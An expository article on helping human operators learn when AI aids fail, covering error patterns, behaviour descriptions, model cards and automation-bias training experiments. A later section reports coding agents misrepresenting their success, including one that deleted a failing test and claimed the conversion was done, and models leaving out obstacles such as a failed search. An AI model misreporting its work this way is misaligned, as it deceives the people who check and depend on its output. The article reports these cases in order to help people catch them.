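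In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user correctly gives the first model only arithmetic questions, but sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus and assumes it can do all mathematics. Suppose the user asks each model 100 questions of every kind they think it can answer, and accepts every answer. If a right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 16, the first model scores 400. The second gets 200 right and 100 wrong and scores −800, even though it can answer everything the first can.

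Vafa and colleagues then compared eight language models with the predicted beliefs. For a user willing to rely on any answer at least 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. For a user who required 99% confidence, GPT-4 matched them worst, though the eight scores were very close, between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. All eight models are long out of date, so the study is better evidence that a more capable model can mislead its users than that current models do.

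People guess badly partly because they judge a language model as they would a person. Dreyfuss and Raux, cited in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), found that people project human ideas of difficulty onto language models. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* reports that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

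People also carry beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants who rated the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next.

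Within each task, participants learned slowly. They saw the correct answer every time, but changed their beliefs only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. For example, suppose someone believes the assistant is right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen nine answers. After one error, Bayes' rule would lower the estimate to 63%, but a typical participant would have lowered it to about 66.5%. An operator who updates this slowly needs to see more failures before changing how they work, and a reliable system rarely fails.

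If people expect AI to find the same things difficult as they do, errors on easy tasks should put them off more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 people. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on either the simplest or the most complex one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

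More errors reduced the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones (23 cents against 25). Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends both on whether a system's pattern of failure matches users' expectations and on how clearly they can see it. Failing on the simplest diagrams is odd, but it is as easy to notice as failing on the most complex ones. They propose testing this by making the errors random or tying them to obscure features, such as unusual characters in the labels.

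Bids also fell less than the difference in error rates would justify. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would bid up to 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual drop was 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted their ability and bid low even after a single error. The average bid also measures how much people relied on the tool overall, not whether they learned which diagrams it could draw.

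### When simpler errors are worth some accuracy

Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers choosing between systems should consider how easily people can learn each system's errors, and that a small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if it makes the errors simpler. Druce and colleagues also suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better teammate. One objection is that a more accurate system makes fewer errors for anyone to catch, and that people may not learn even a simple pattern.

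The 4 and 16 payoffs can show when each side is right. Suppose developers can choose between two aids for the analyst. The simple aid is 90% accurate: it gets every image of one recognisable kind wrong and all others right. The scattered aid is more accurate, but its errors have no pattern, so the analyst should accept all its answers.

| Aid | What the analyst does | Average points per image |
|---|---|---|
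| Simple, 90% accurate | Checks exactly the images it gets wrong | 3.6 |
| Simple, 90% accurate | Checks those and as many others (over-general) | 3.2 |
| Simple, 90% accurate | Checks only half of those (over-fitted) | 2.8 |
| Simple, 90% accurate | Accepts everything | 2.0 |
| Scattered, 95% accurate | Accepts everything | 3.0 |
| Scattered, 99% accurate | Accepts everything | 3.8 |

An analyst who has learned the pattern does better with an aid whose errors follow a simple pattern than with one that makes half as many errors but scatters them. But if the aid with scattered errors is 99% accurate, the analyst does better with that one, even if they know the other aid's error pattern perfectly.

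An analyst earns 4 points for accepting a right answer, loses 16 for accepting a wrong one, and scores 0 for catching a wrong one by checking. If the simple aid is wrong on a share s of images and the analyst catches every error, they earn 4 − 4s points per image on average. If the scattered aid is wrong on a share e and they accept every answer, they earn 4 − 20e. The scattered aid is better only if e is less than s/5, so it has to be more than 98% accurate to beat a simple aid that is 90% accurate. If accepting a wrong answer lost only 4 points, the scattered aid would need fewer than half as many errors as the simple aid, or more than 95% accuracy in this example. Simple errors are therefore a bigger advantage when wrong answers lose more points.

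This calculation assumes that the analyst learns the whole pattern. If they catch only a share q of the simple aid's errors, and check nothing else, they earn 2.0 + 1.6q points per image. To do better than with the scattered aid at 95% accuracy, they must catch more than 62.5% of the simple aid's errors. Most users in the Stall Catchers experiment could not name the assistant's main type of error, so developers can't assume that operators will learn this much on their own.

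A later study also supports the objection. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained programs to maximise the expected score of a human-AI team instead of their own accuracy. They assumed that a user accepts an answer when the program is at least 75% confident in it and otherwise solves the problem alone. In twelve comparisons with programs trained in the usual way, the expected score, which depends on the program's stated confidence, rose in ten. The score from counting right and wrong answers rose in only three, all on artificial data, and fell in all eight comparisons that used real data about loans, reoffending and hospital deaths. The study does not test whether simpler errors help, because the assumed users followed a confidence threshold and did not have to learn a pattern. It does show that developers who give up accuracy to improve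 the team's performance can make it worse.

*Navigating AI Errors* notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors. Developers choosing between a simple aid and a more accurate one would therefore do best to test both with the people who will use them, count the errors those people catch, and repeat the test if an update moves the error boundary.

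## Teaching failures through written descriptions

Testers who know that the invented aerial-image aid often fails on partly hidden vehicles can put this in writing for analysts:

> When trees, walls or netting hide part of the vehicle, the aid is wrong about 40% of the time. Check these images by hand.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) use the term "behaviour descriptions" for statements that tell users how an AI system performs on a subgroup of cases. For example, the makers of a spam filter might tell users that it wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time.

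### What makes a description useful

Cabrera and colleagues drew three criteria for descriptions from earlier research. A description should be actionable, so that users can decide whether to override the AI and what to do instead. It should be simple enough to remember, partly because people in one earlier study became worse at detecting a model's errors when they saw more details about the model. It should also be significant, covering a failure that is common or has serious consequences, because people who constantly see warnings start to ignore them.

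A behaviour description covers how often a type of answer is wrong, while an explanation covers why the AI gave a particular answer. If the aid identifies a vehicle as a lorry, an explanation might highlight the parts of the image that led to that answer. Developers can produce an explanation for an image that nobody has tested, whereas the 40% figure comes from comparing 100 answers with the truth. But a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation, and Cabrera and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether it was right or wrong. Users can have both a description and an explanation.

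A written description of a failure lets people work with an imperfect system until developers can fix the failure. A fix is preferable, but retraining a model to correct one failure can cause others, and the extra training data may be expensive or hard to find.

### Testing descriptions on three tasks

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each one of three classification tasks. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had recommendations from an AI, and 25 had the same recommendations plus descriptions of the AI's behaviour. The researchers excluded 16 people, most for failing an attention check.

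Everyone classified 30 cases. The researchers made up the AI's answers to control where it failed, but told both groups with an AI that it was 90% accurate. Its answers were right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five in one subgroup and one of five in another, or 73% overall. On the ten subgroup cases, people in the third group also saw a description, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

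| Task | Subgroup with 40% accuracy | Subgroup with 20% accuracy | Overall accuracy with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Significantly higher than for people working alone, but lower than the AI's own accuracy |
| Classify satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses | No significant difference; people working alone were already about 90% accurate |
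| Identify birds | Two species of wren | Two species of woodpecker | Significantly higher than for people working alone, and higher than the AI's own accuracy |

The descriptions did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the tasks, compared with giving people the same AI without them. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. It therefore supports giving people an AI with descriptions over giving them no AI, but is weaker evidence that the descriptions themselves help.

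The descriptions helped most clearly in correcting known failures. People working alone could usually tell the two woodpeckers apart, but those who saw only the AI's recommendations did significantly worse. People who also saw the descriptions did significantly better than those who saw only the recommendations. This did not happen with the wrens, or with either subgroup in the other two tasks. On the satellite images, people were good enough at the task to correct the AI's errors without being warned.

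The fake reviews show why a description needs to include an instruction. Participants had only two choices, so whenever the AI was wrong, the opposite answer was right. Accepting every AI answer would have got 22 of the 30 reviews right, and reversing its answer on just the ten subgroup reviews would have raised that to 26. But people who saw the descriptions did not do significantly better on those ten reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override the AI, even when they knew it was probably wrong. An instruction to choose the opposite answer might have helped, though the study did not test one.

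The descriptions may also have led people to follow the AI more often on the 20 ordinary cases, where it was 95% accurate. People who saw the descriptions tended to do this in all three tasks. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the AI seems more reliable when its errors belong to a few predictable subgroups. They consider this increase in reliance the more consistent of the two effects, but the significant differences they report on ordinary cases are between people with and without an AI, so the extra effect of the descriptions is uncertain. If it is real, a warning about one failure can reduce under-reliance on the AI in other cases.

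People who saw the descriptions also improved as they worked, by about 0.6 percentage points per case on the reviews and 0.3 on the birds. Their trust in the AI did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only its recommendations, and they did not find it more helpful.

In the experiment, each description appeared on the screen exactly when it applied, which made it easier to use than a manual because participants didn't have to remember it or decide whether the case fitted. The aerial-image aid could do the same only if a program could detect partly hidden vehicles. Otherwise, analysts would have to recognise them unaided.

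### Finding and writing rules automatically

Cabrera and colleagues chose the subgroups and made the AI fail on them. With a real system, someone has to find the subgroups first. In an earlier experiment by Mozannar and others, participants tried to describe a simulated AI's failures themselves after seeing examples. Only half described the failures accurately, and those who did performed significantly better.

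Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore wrote a program, IntegrAI, to do this work for them. It uses a form of subgroup discovery, but looks for cases in which people make poor use of the AI, not simply cases in which the AI fails:

1. The researchers record people's answers without the AI, then note when the same people choose to use its answers.
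2. The program looks for regions of similar cases where one rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would reduce errors.
3. A language model reads 15 cases from inside a region and five from outside, and describes what sets the region apart.
4. The program finds the case outside the region that best fits the description and the case inside that fits it worst. The language model uses both to write a better description, and the program repeats this step.

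The program scores a region by how much its rule would improve on people's existing habits:

gain = Σ (error under the current habit − error under the rule)

The sum covers every case in the region, with an error counted as 1 and a right answer as 0. Suppose people make 30 errors on 100 images and would make 20 if they ignored the AI. The gain from a rule telling them to ignore it is then 10. If people already ignore the AI on those images, the gain is zero, however often the AI is wrong. The program also requires that a region be neither too small nor too large and that most of its cases call for the same action.

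Contrasting cases can make a description more precise. In one example, the region contained images of empty motorways at night. The language model's first description mentioned the motorway, the darkness and the weather, but not the lack of traffic, because the image captions listed only the cars that were present. The program then found a picture of a busy city street at night that was similar to the description but outside the region. After two revisions, the description specified an uncongested motorway.

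### Better results on roads but not on exams

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the method on blurred road images. Participants decided whether each image contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model that was about as accurate as they were. Some participants first took ten short lessons, one for each region. In each lesson, they judged an image, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then saw the region's rule and description, along with more images from the region.

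Participants who took the lessons were right on 82.6% of the test images, compared with 77.2% for those who had the AI but no lessons, a statistically significant difference. They also took less time per image, 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8. A third group practised on examples from regions found by another program, but saw no descriptions. They were right on 80.4% of the images, which was not significantly better than with no lessons. This suggests that the descriptions or the choice of regions mattered, but the study does not isolate the effect of the text because the lessons combined it with practice.

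Everyone in the study, including those without lessons, also read a one-page card that listed the AI's accuracy on six subgroups, such as 86% on images with no traffic lights and 62% on images with one to four. Participants could not easily act on these two figures, because they didn't yet know whether an image contained a traffic light.

The same method did not help on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Participants could use answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. Those who took seven lessons answered 74.4% of questions correctly, compared with 75.0% for those who took none. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons didn't help because GPT-3.5 was far more accurate than people working alone (72.9% against 52.8%), and because the short explanations it gave with its answers often expressed uncertainty, which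 may already have given people enough warning.

The gap in accuracy matters because people benefit from ignoring an AI only if they have a more accurate alternative. Suppose GPT-3.5 is right on half the questions in its five weakest subjects, and people who learn to ignore it there might be right on 53% by answering on their own. These subjects made up about a third of those tested, so overall accuracy would rise by only about one percentage point, too little for a study of this size to detect. In the aerial-image example, an analyst who checks an image by hand always finds the right answer, so knowing about a failure helps more.

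On-screen reminders did not help either. When participants on the road task took the lessons and then saw the relevant rule beside each image, their accuracy was 79.9%, lower than with the lessons alone. On the exam questions, people who saw only the reminders were right 69.8% of the time and took about six seconds longer per question, though the drop in accuracy was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

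### Which patterns are worth teaching

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why the lessons on exam questions had failed. GPT-3.5's errors might have had no patterns worth teaching, or the program might have described the patterns badly. People might also have learned something that did not show up in their accuracy with the AI's help.

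To decide which patterns are worth teaching, they defined two measures:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the system's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Coverage shows how much of the problem a warning would address. The error ratio shows how well the warning separates wrong answers from right ones. For the aerial-image aid, the figures are:

| Group of images | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
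|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle partly hidden | 40 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Vehicle in clear view | 60 | 840 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Vehicle in clear view with a long shadow | 24 | 36 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

A warning about vehicles in clear view would cover most of the errors but would make analysts check 14 right answers for every wrong one. Warnings about partly hidden vehicles and long shadows would together cover 64% of the errors and require checking only 160 of the 1,000 images. (The long-shadow figures assume that a count on new images confirms the pattern.)

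How high the error ratio should be depends on the consequences. On the analyst's scale of 4 and 16 points, accepting a whole group of answers earns

4 × right − 16 × wrong

The result is negative when the error ratio is above 4/16, or 0.25, which is equivalent to accuracy below the analyst's 80% threshold. If checking earns nothing, the cutoff is always the gain from a right answer divided by the loss from a wrong one. Stringham and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.5 for their study. At that cutoff or above, the model is wrong at least a third of the time. They note that a lower cutoff may be appropriate in fields such as medicine.

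### Finding patterns that testers already know

Stringham and colleagues looked for teachable patterns using labels people had already given the questions. For MMLU, the labels were subjects within mathematics and health. They also used MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by 49 skills, such as multiplying fractions.

GPT-3.5's errors did form patterns. All five MMLU mathematics subjects passed the cutoff, so users could have learned one simple rule, which is not to rely on GPT-3.5 for that kind of mathematics. Two health subjects also passed, covering 36.7% of its errors on health questions. On MathCAMPS, five skills passed, covering 37.6% of its errors. For the more capable GPT-4o, only one skill passed, covering 11.2% of its errors. The errors may also form other patterns that don't match these labels.

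The researchers then tested whether four automatic methods could rediscover the known patterns from the models' answers. For each pattern, they took the closest description a method produced. Another language model, o3-mini, scored the match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect), and its scores agreed closely with a human's. The table gives average scores for runs in which the methods did not see the tested model's written reasoning.

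| Method | How it works | Range of scores | Score for GPT-3.5 on MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | GPT-4o reads all the wrong answers and describes what they have in common | 2.9–4.5 | 4.5 |
| D5 | GPT-4o contrasts wrong answers with right ones | 2.4–3.4 | 2.9 |
| IntegrAI | The program by Mozannar and colleagues, adapted to look only for the AI's errors | 2.4–3.1 | 2.4 |
| Mapper Graphs | A program merges neighbouring clusters of errors, then GPT-4o describes each one | 1.7–4.5 | 4.5 |

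Stringham and colleagues judged that a description scoring 4 usually had enough detail to teach, while one scoring 3 often left out something important and could mislead. For abstract algebra, the direct method's description scored 4 by naming topics such as field extensions and cyclic groups. IntegrAI's description, "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", scored 3. Users can recognise cyclic groups in a question more easily than they can decide whether it is complex.

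Giving the methods access to the model's step-by-step reasoning had mixed results. In some cases the descriptions became vaguer, referring to how complex a problem was or how many steps it needed. Having fewer patterns to find did not help. GPT-4o had only one, and no method accurately recovered it without seeing the model's reasoning.

These scores may make the methods look more useful than they are. A method's score rises when it finds a known pattern but does not fall when it also produces false ones, which users would then learn. Some of the methods were also given the number of patterns in advance. Testers would therefore have to check each description on new cases before giving it to operators.

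### Predicting errors after a lesson

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether people could predict GPT-3.5's errors, rather than whether they answered more questions correctly with its help. They recruited 20 people, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, after a trial with online workers produced too many careless or confused responses. For each of 20 MMLU questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were unsure. They then learned about the AI's strengths and weaknesses and repeated the test with the same questions in a random order.

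After the lesson, 18 of the 20 participants predicted the AI system's errors better than they had before. The improvement was statistically significant and large, at 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d). It averaged 20 percentage points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for those with it. But one person was still right only 25% of the time.

The results varied greatly by subject:

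| Subject | Right before the lesson | Right after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| General facts about the world | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People probably applied some descriptions too broadly. They had learned that GPT-3.5 tended to do well on sociology, and may have assumed that this included moral scenarios. They predicted failure on moral scenarios 16 times before the lesson and only three times afterwards. They may also have applied a warning about calculations to questions on statistics and machine learning. Adding similar cases that a description does not cover could prevent some of these mistakes, for example "This does not apply to questions about ethics."

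The size of the overall improvement is uncertain. No comparison group repeated the test without a lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Five questions also matched none of the descriptions, and the right response was to recognise this. Nobody did so before the lesson, when they had seen no descriptions, but 63% of the responses to them were right afterwards. If the overall score includes these questions, they alone would raise it by about 16 percentage points. But predictions improved in nine of the 14 subjects and worsened in four, so the lesson did more than teach people to recognise these five questions.

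The lesson improved some predictions using the same descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues' program had written, so poor descriptions are unlikely to be the only reason the earlier lessons failed. The two studies suggest that people can learn to predict some of an AI's errors without answering more questions correctly, though Stringham and colleagues did not measure both results in the same people. For operators who can't do a task themselves, a description needs to include another option, such as asking a specialist or leaving the question unanswered.

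### Newer models and rarer errors

Stringham and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the Claude 3 models, which newer models have since superseded. As models improve, fewer groups of questions may have an error ratio as high as 0.5. The drop from five teachable skills with GPT-3.5 to one with GPT-4o is consistent with this, but it is only one comparison. The remaining errors may also be harder to describe.

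A rare failure can be worth teaching if it is serious. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports that AI agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real programming sessions. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert.

If 2% of reports are misleading, the error ratio is 2/98, or 1 to 49. Checking every report is worthwhile only if accepting a misleading one does more than 49 times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. That could be true of software that controls payments. For less critical work, a quick check for the known failure may be better. For example, programmers could compare the number of tests before and after the agent's work without rereading all the code.

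### Model cards and system cards

Developers already publish documents about how their models perform. A model card summarises a model's intended use, test results and limitations. A system card usually covers a wider range of tests and the safeguards around the model. In fields such as medicine, suppliers also provide instructions for use, which set out a product's purpose and precautions. Behaviour descriptions would fit naturally in these instructions.

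Many model cards contain little for operators to act on. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards for popular models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. A keyword search found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them, but the search does not show whether that material was useful. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a larger analysis in which sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) notes that when a card does include limitations, it may describe them for the system as a whole. A general warning that a model "may make mistakes" does not help an operator decide which answers to check.

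Part of the reason is that the readers of model cards are often developers who want to know whether a model will help their own product meet legal and ethical requirements (Puhlfürß, 2025, *Model Cards Revisited*). A bank employee who reads loan summaries, by contrast, uses the finished product, which may add its own instructions, search tools and safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that most system cards concentrate on the underlying model and leave out these other parts. Few system cards record failures in use and what the developer did about them.

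System cards for the most advanced models are far more detailed, but they are not simple. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents regularly, writes that much of their content has to be there in case something goes wrong. A thorough record is valuable to outside experts, but an operator can't remember it while working.

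The contents also follow the developer's categories of risk more than the user's tasks. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra devotes about one page to invented facts and more than 25 to how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Some of the main findings are comparisons with earlier models. For example, OpenAI's *Safety Overview* describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A user who doesn't know how often the older model failed can't tell from this how often the new one does.

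Some findings could become good behaviour descriptions with more work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in some tests these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An organisation could turn this finding into a warning for its staff:

> If the agent's search tool fails, it may answer anyway without telling you. Before accepting its answer, open the sources it cites.

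The warning is simple and includes an action, but staff also need to know whether the problem is common enough in their own work to justify the check. The organisation could switch off the search tool in 100 of its usual tasks and count how often the agent doesn't mention that the search failed. It would also need to know how often searches fail in ordinary work, because the number of affected answers depends on both rates.

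There is less evidence on whether people can apply these documents. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), participants completed a task using a short card on an AI system's risks and benefits. Some found the card too simple, and one compliance expert wanted more guidance on the system's complex aspects. *MetaGAI* cites research in which interactive model cards helped users understand a model's behaviour better. These results suggest giving operators a few short descriptions, with links to the test results for those who need more detail. Neither result shows that readers became better at predicting when a system would fail.

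## Training operators with failures they experience

Operators who experience a failure in training learn what it looks like and practise dealing with it, which they would not do by just reading that the system can fail. This advantage may grow during ordinary work, when a reliable system gives one correct answer after another and checking starts to seem unnecessary. Trainers can provide the experience with seeded failures, such as exercise images that the invented aerial-image aid gets wrong.

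### Missed alarms on a simulated spacecraft

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared people who had experienced failures in training with people who had only heard that failures were possible. 24 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, and the researchers excluded one who didn't follow the instructions. The system ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a series of actions, which the student carried out.

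The students could also detect faults and check diagnoses without the aid, by looking at tank levels, gas flows and graphs. This took some effort because they had to click on each reading, which disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks to keep up with.

Everyone first spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers told them all that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten training faults correctly for the warned group, but raised no alarm for two of them for the experienced group. Students in the experienced group recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit so that they would know about both missed alarms.

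The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the 10th and 13th, which could lead to omission errors, and gave a false diagnosis for the 14th, which could lead to a commission error.

| Failure of the aid | Errors in the warned group | Errors in the experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm for fault 10 | 80% | 18.2% |
| No alarm for fault 13 | 22.2% | 18.2% |
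| False diagnosis of fault 14 | About 74% across both groups | Almost the same in each group |

The figures for fault 10 correspond to eight of ten people and two of eleven. The groups were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. By fault 13 the warned group had caught up, probably because its members had just been through a missed alarm themselves and learned from it what the others had learned in training. On a real spacecraft, that missed alarm would have been a fault that nobody noticed until it became critical.

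Experiencing missed alarms also made people watch the spacecraft more closely when nothing seemed to be wrong. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, the experienced group looked up about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the warned group. But when the aid offered a diagnosis, the experienced group was no more careful than the warned group, and both checked only about 60% of the relevant readings on average.

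With 23 people, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on commission errors. Even if the two groups had identical error rates, the data would be compatible with a true difference of roughly 35 percentage points in either direction. The warning was also less specific than the behaviour descriptions that Cabrera and colleagues tested, so the result doesn't show that a precise written description would have done as badly.

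### Why one failure does not prepare operators for another

Bahner and Manzey had already run a similar experiment with Hüper, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training rather than missed alarms. Participants who had experienced the false diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard a warning, but they did not look at more readings while the aid indicated that all was well. This second finding came from an exploratory analysis, which is weaker evidence than a planned test, but it mirrors the result for missed alarms.

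People in these experiments seem to have judged the reliability of the alarm and the diagnosis separately. This is the specificity that Lee and See describe, and it keeps an operator from rejecting good diagnoses because an alarm once failed. But operators may also fail to apply what they learn about one function to another. An earlier study by Muir and Moray, however, found that distrust did spread between functions.

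Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every automated function and the ways in which it can fail. For the aerial-image aid, trainers could start from the three functions in the safety team's failure list:

| Function | Seeded failure | What the trainee has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the vehicle | The aid misidentifies a lorry partly covered by netting | Notice the netting and check by hand |
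| Show how confident the aid is | The aid shows high confidence in a wrong answer about a vehicle with a long shadow | Check despite the high figure |
| Warn about images the aid is not meant for | A snowy image appears without a warning | Recognise that nobody has tested the aid in snow |

An analyst who has practised only on partly hidden vehicles may still assume that the aid will warn about snow. Trainers won't know to include cases where that warning fails unless testers have found them, so the training can cover only the failures found in testing.

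### The effect of a single false diagnosis

A larger experiment with a similar simulation tested whether one failure helps people catch another of the same kind. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported the results, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gave a fuller account. The researchers trained 88 engineering students to diagnose faults by hand and admitted only those who passed a test. They then told everyone that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnosis before confirming it.

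The aid gave every participant a false diagnosis at the end of the session, and gave half of them one at the start as well. In between, it gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses. The table shows how many participants followed the final false diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier false diagnosis | One earlier false diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
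| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

One false diagnosis at the start cut commission errors by more than three-quarters. Among people who worked through the 20 correct diagnoses, those who had experienced the early failure checked 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's answers, compared with 92.0% for the others. They stayed more careful with all of the aid's diagnoses for the rest of the session, so trainers may not need to stage every error a function could make to get operators to check it.

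Some people checked readings without taking them in. Of the 11 people who followed the final false diagnosis, six had skipped at least one reading they needed. The other five had looked at them all, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen when the researchers stopped the simulation and questioned them. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". In another of their experiments, 11 of the 18 people who followed a false diagnosis had looked at every necessary reading. Those who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading when it contradicted the aid.

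Training that only tells people to check may therefore lead them to click without paying attention. Before operators confirm a diagnosis, trainers could ask them to say what a reading shows and what it would show if the aid were wrong. Similarly, an analyst might describe the visible parts of a vehicle before looking at the aid's answer. This remedy addresses a failure seen in the spacecraft experiments, although those experiments did not test it.

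### Whether training can prevent automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review published the same year that Reichenbach and colleagues reported their results, found automation bias in both novices and experts. It concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent this bias, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. These conclusions appear to contradict the results of the spacecraft experiments, although Manzey was an author of both studies.

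Failure training reduced errors in the spacecraft experiments but did not eliminate them. Two of the 11 people in the experienced group missed the fault each time the aid raised no alarm. In the larger experiment, two of 44 people followed a false diagnosis even though they had met one before, and with so few people the true rate could be as high as about 15%. Whether these results conflict with the review depends partly on what "prevent" means. They support the review if its claim is that some automation bias will remain after any training, but contradict it if the claim is that training has no useful effect.

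The kind of training also matters. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), students flew a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs, with an imperfect automated aid. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second group that they had to. They taught a third group what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Out of six chances to make a commission error by following a wrong instruction, students told that they could check made 3.8 errors on average, those told that they had to check made 3.3, and those taught about the errors made 2.6, significantly fewer than either of the other groups.

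None of this training reduced omission errors. Adding a second crew member or displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not help either. The students practised for only five minutes, and the lesson explained the errors without making anyone experience them.

Explaining the two errors may have helped only with commission errors because a recommendation can remind the operator of the lesson, while a missed alarm gives no such reminder. To avoid omission errors, operators need a habit of checking even when all seems well. People who had experienced missed alarms in the spacecraft simulation did check more often. Explanation and experience were tested in different experiments, so the results only suggest that experience builds this habit better.

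The review also found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. Training can change how people divide their attention, but it doesn't increase the amount they have.

### Newer experiments with AI advice

All participants in the spacecraft experiments received a warning, so the results can't show whether the warning helped. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. Participants used the proportion of dark and light cells in a tissue sample to judge whether a patient had a fictitious disease. They classified 60 samples with recommendations from an AI system, then 25 without them. For each participant, the system's errors were all of one kind, either false positives or false negatives.

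| Experiment | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 people read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, 52 that it was right 80% of the time, and 59 received no figure | Stressing the risk of error did more than stressing accuracy to stop people following wrong advice and acquiring the AI's bias |
| 2 | 100 people read a general warning about AI errors and biases, and 98 did not | The warning reduced how far people acquired the AI's bias |
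| 3 | 81 people used the AI with a warning, 84 used it without one, and 78 received a warning but no AI | The warning gave some protection, but people with AI advice still made more errors than those working alone |

The "20% wrong" and "80% right" messages contain the same information, so a training course can apply this result just by stating error rates instead of accuracy. The third experiment shows that a warning isn't enough, since people using a flawed AI did worse than people with no AI. Vicente and Matute did not include a group that trained on seeded failures, so their results don't show whether experiencing failures would have helped people using the AI do as well as those without it.

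In an earlier study by the same two researchers, people who had worked with a biased AI acquired its bias and kept making its characteristic mistakes when they classified samples on their own. Seeded failures carry this risk too, because a trainee who isn't told which answers were wrong may learn the error instead of the need to check. Vicente and colleagues (2025) also call for careful use and continuous evaluation of AI in training because it may affect what trainees learn.

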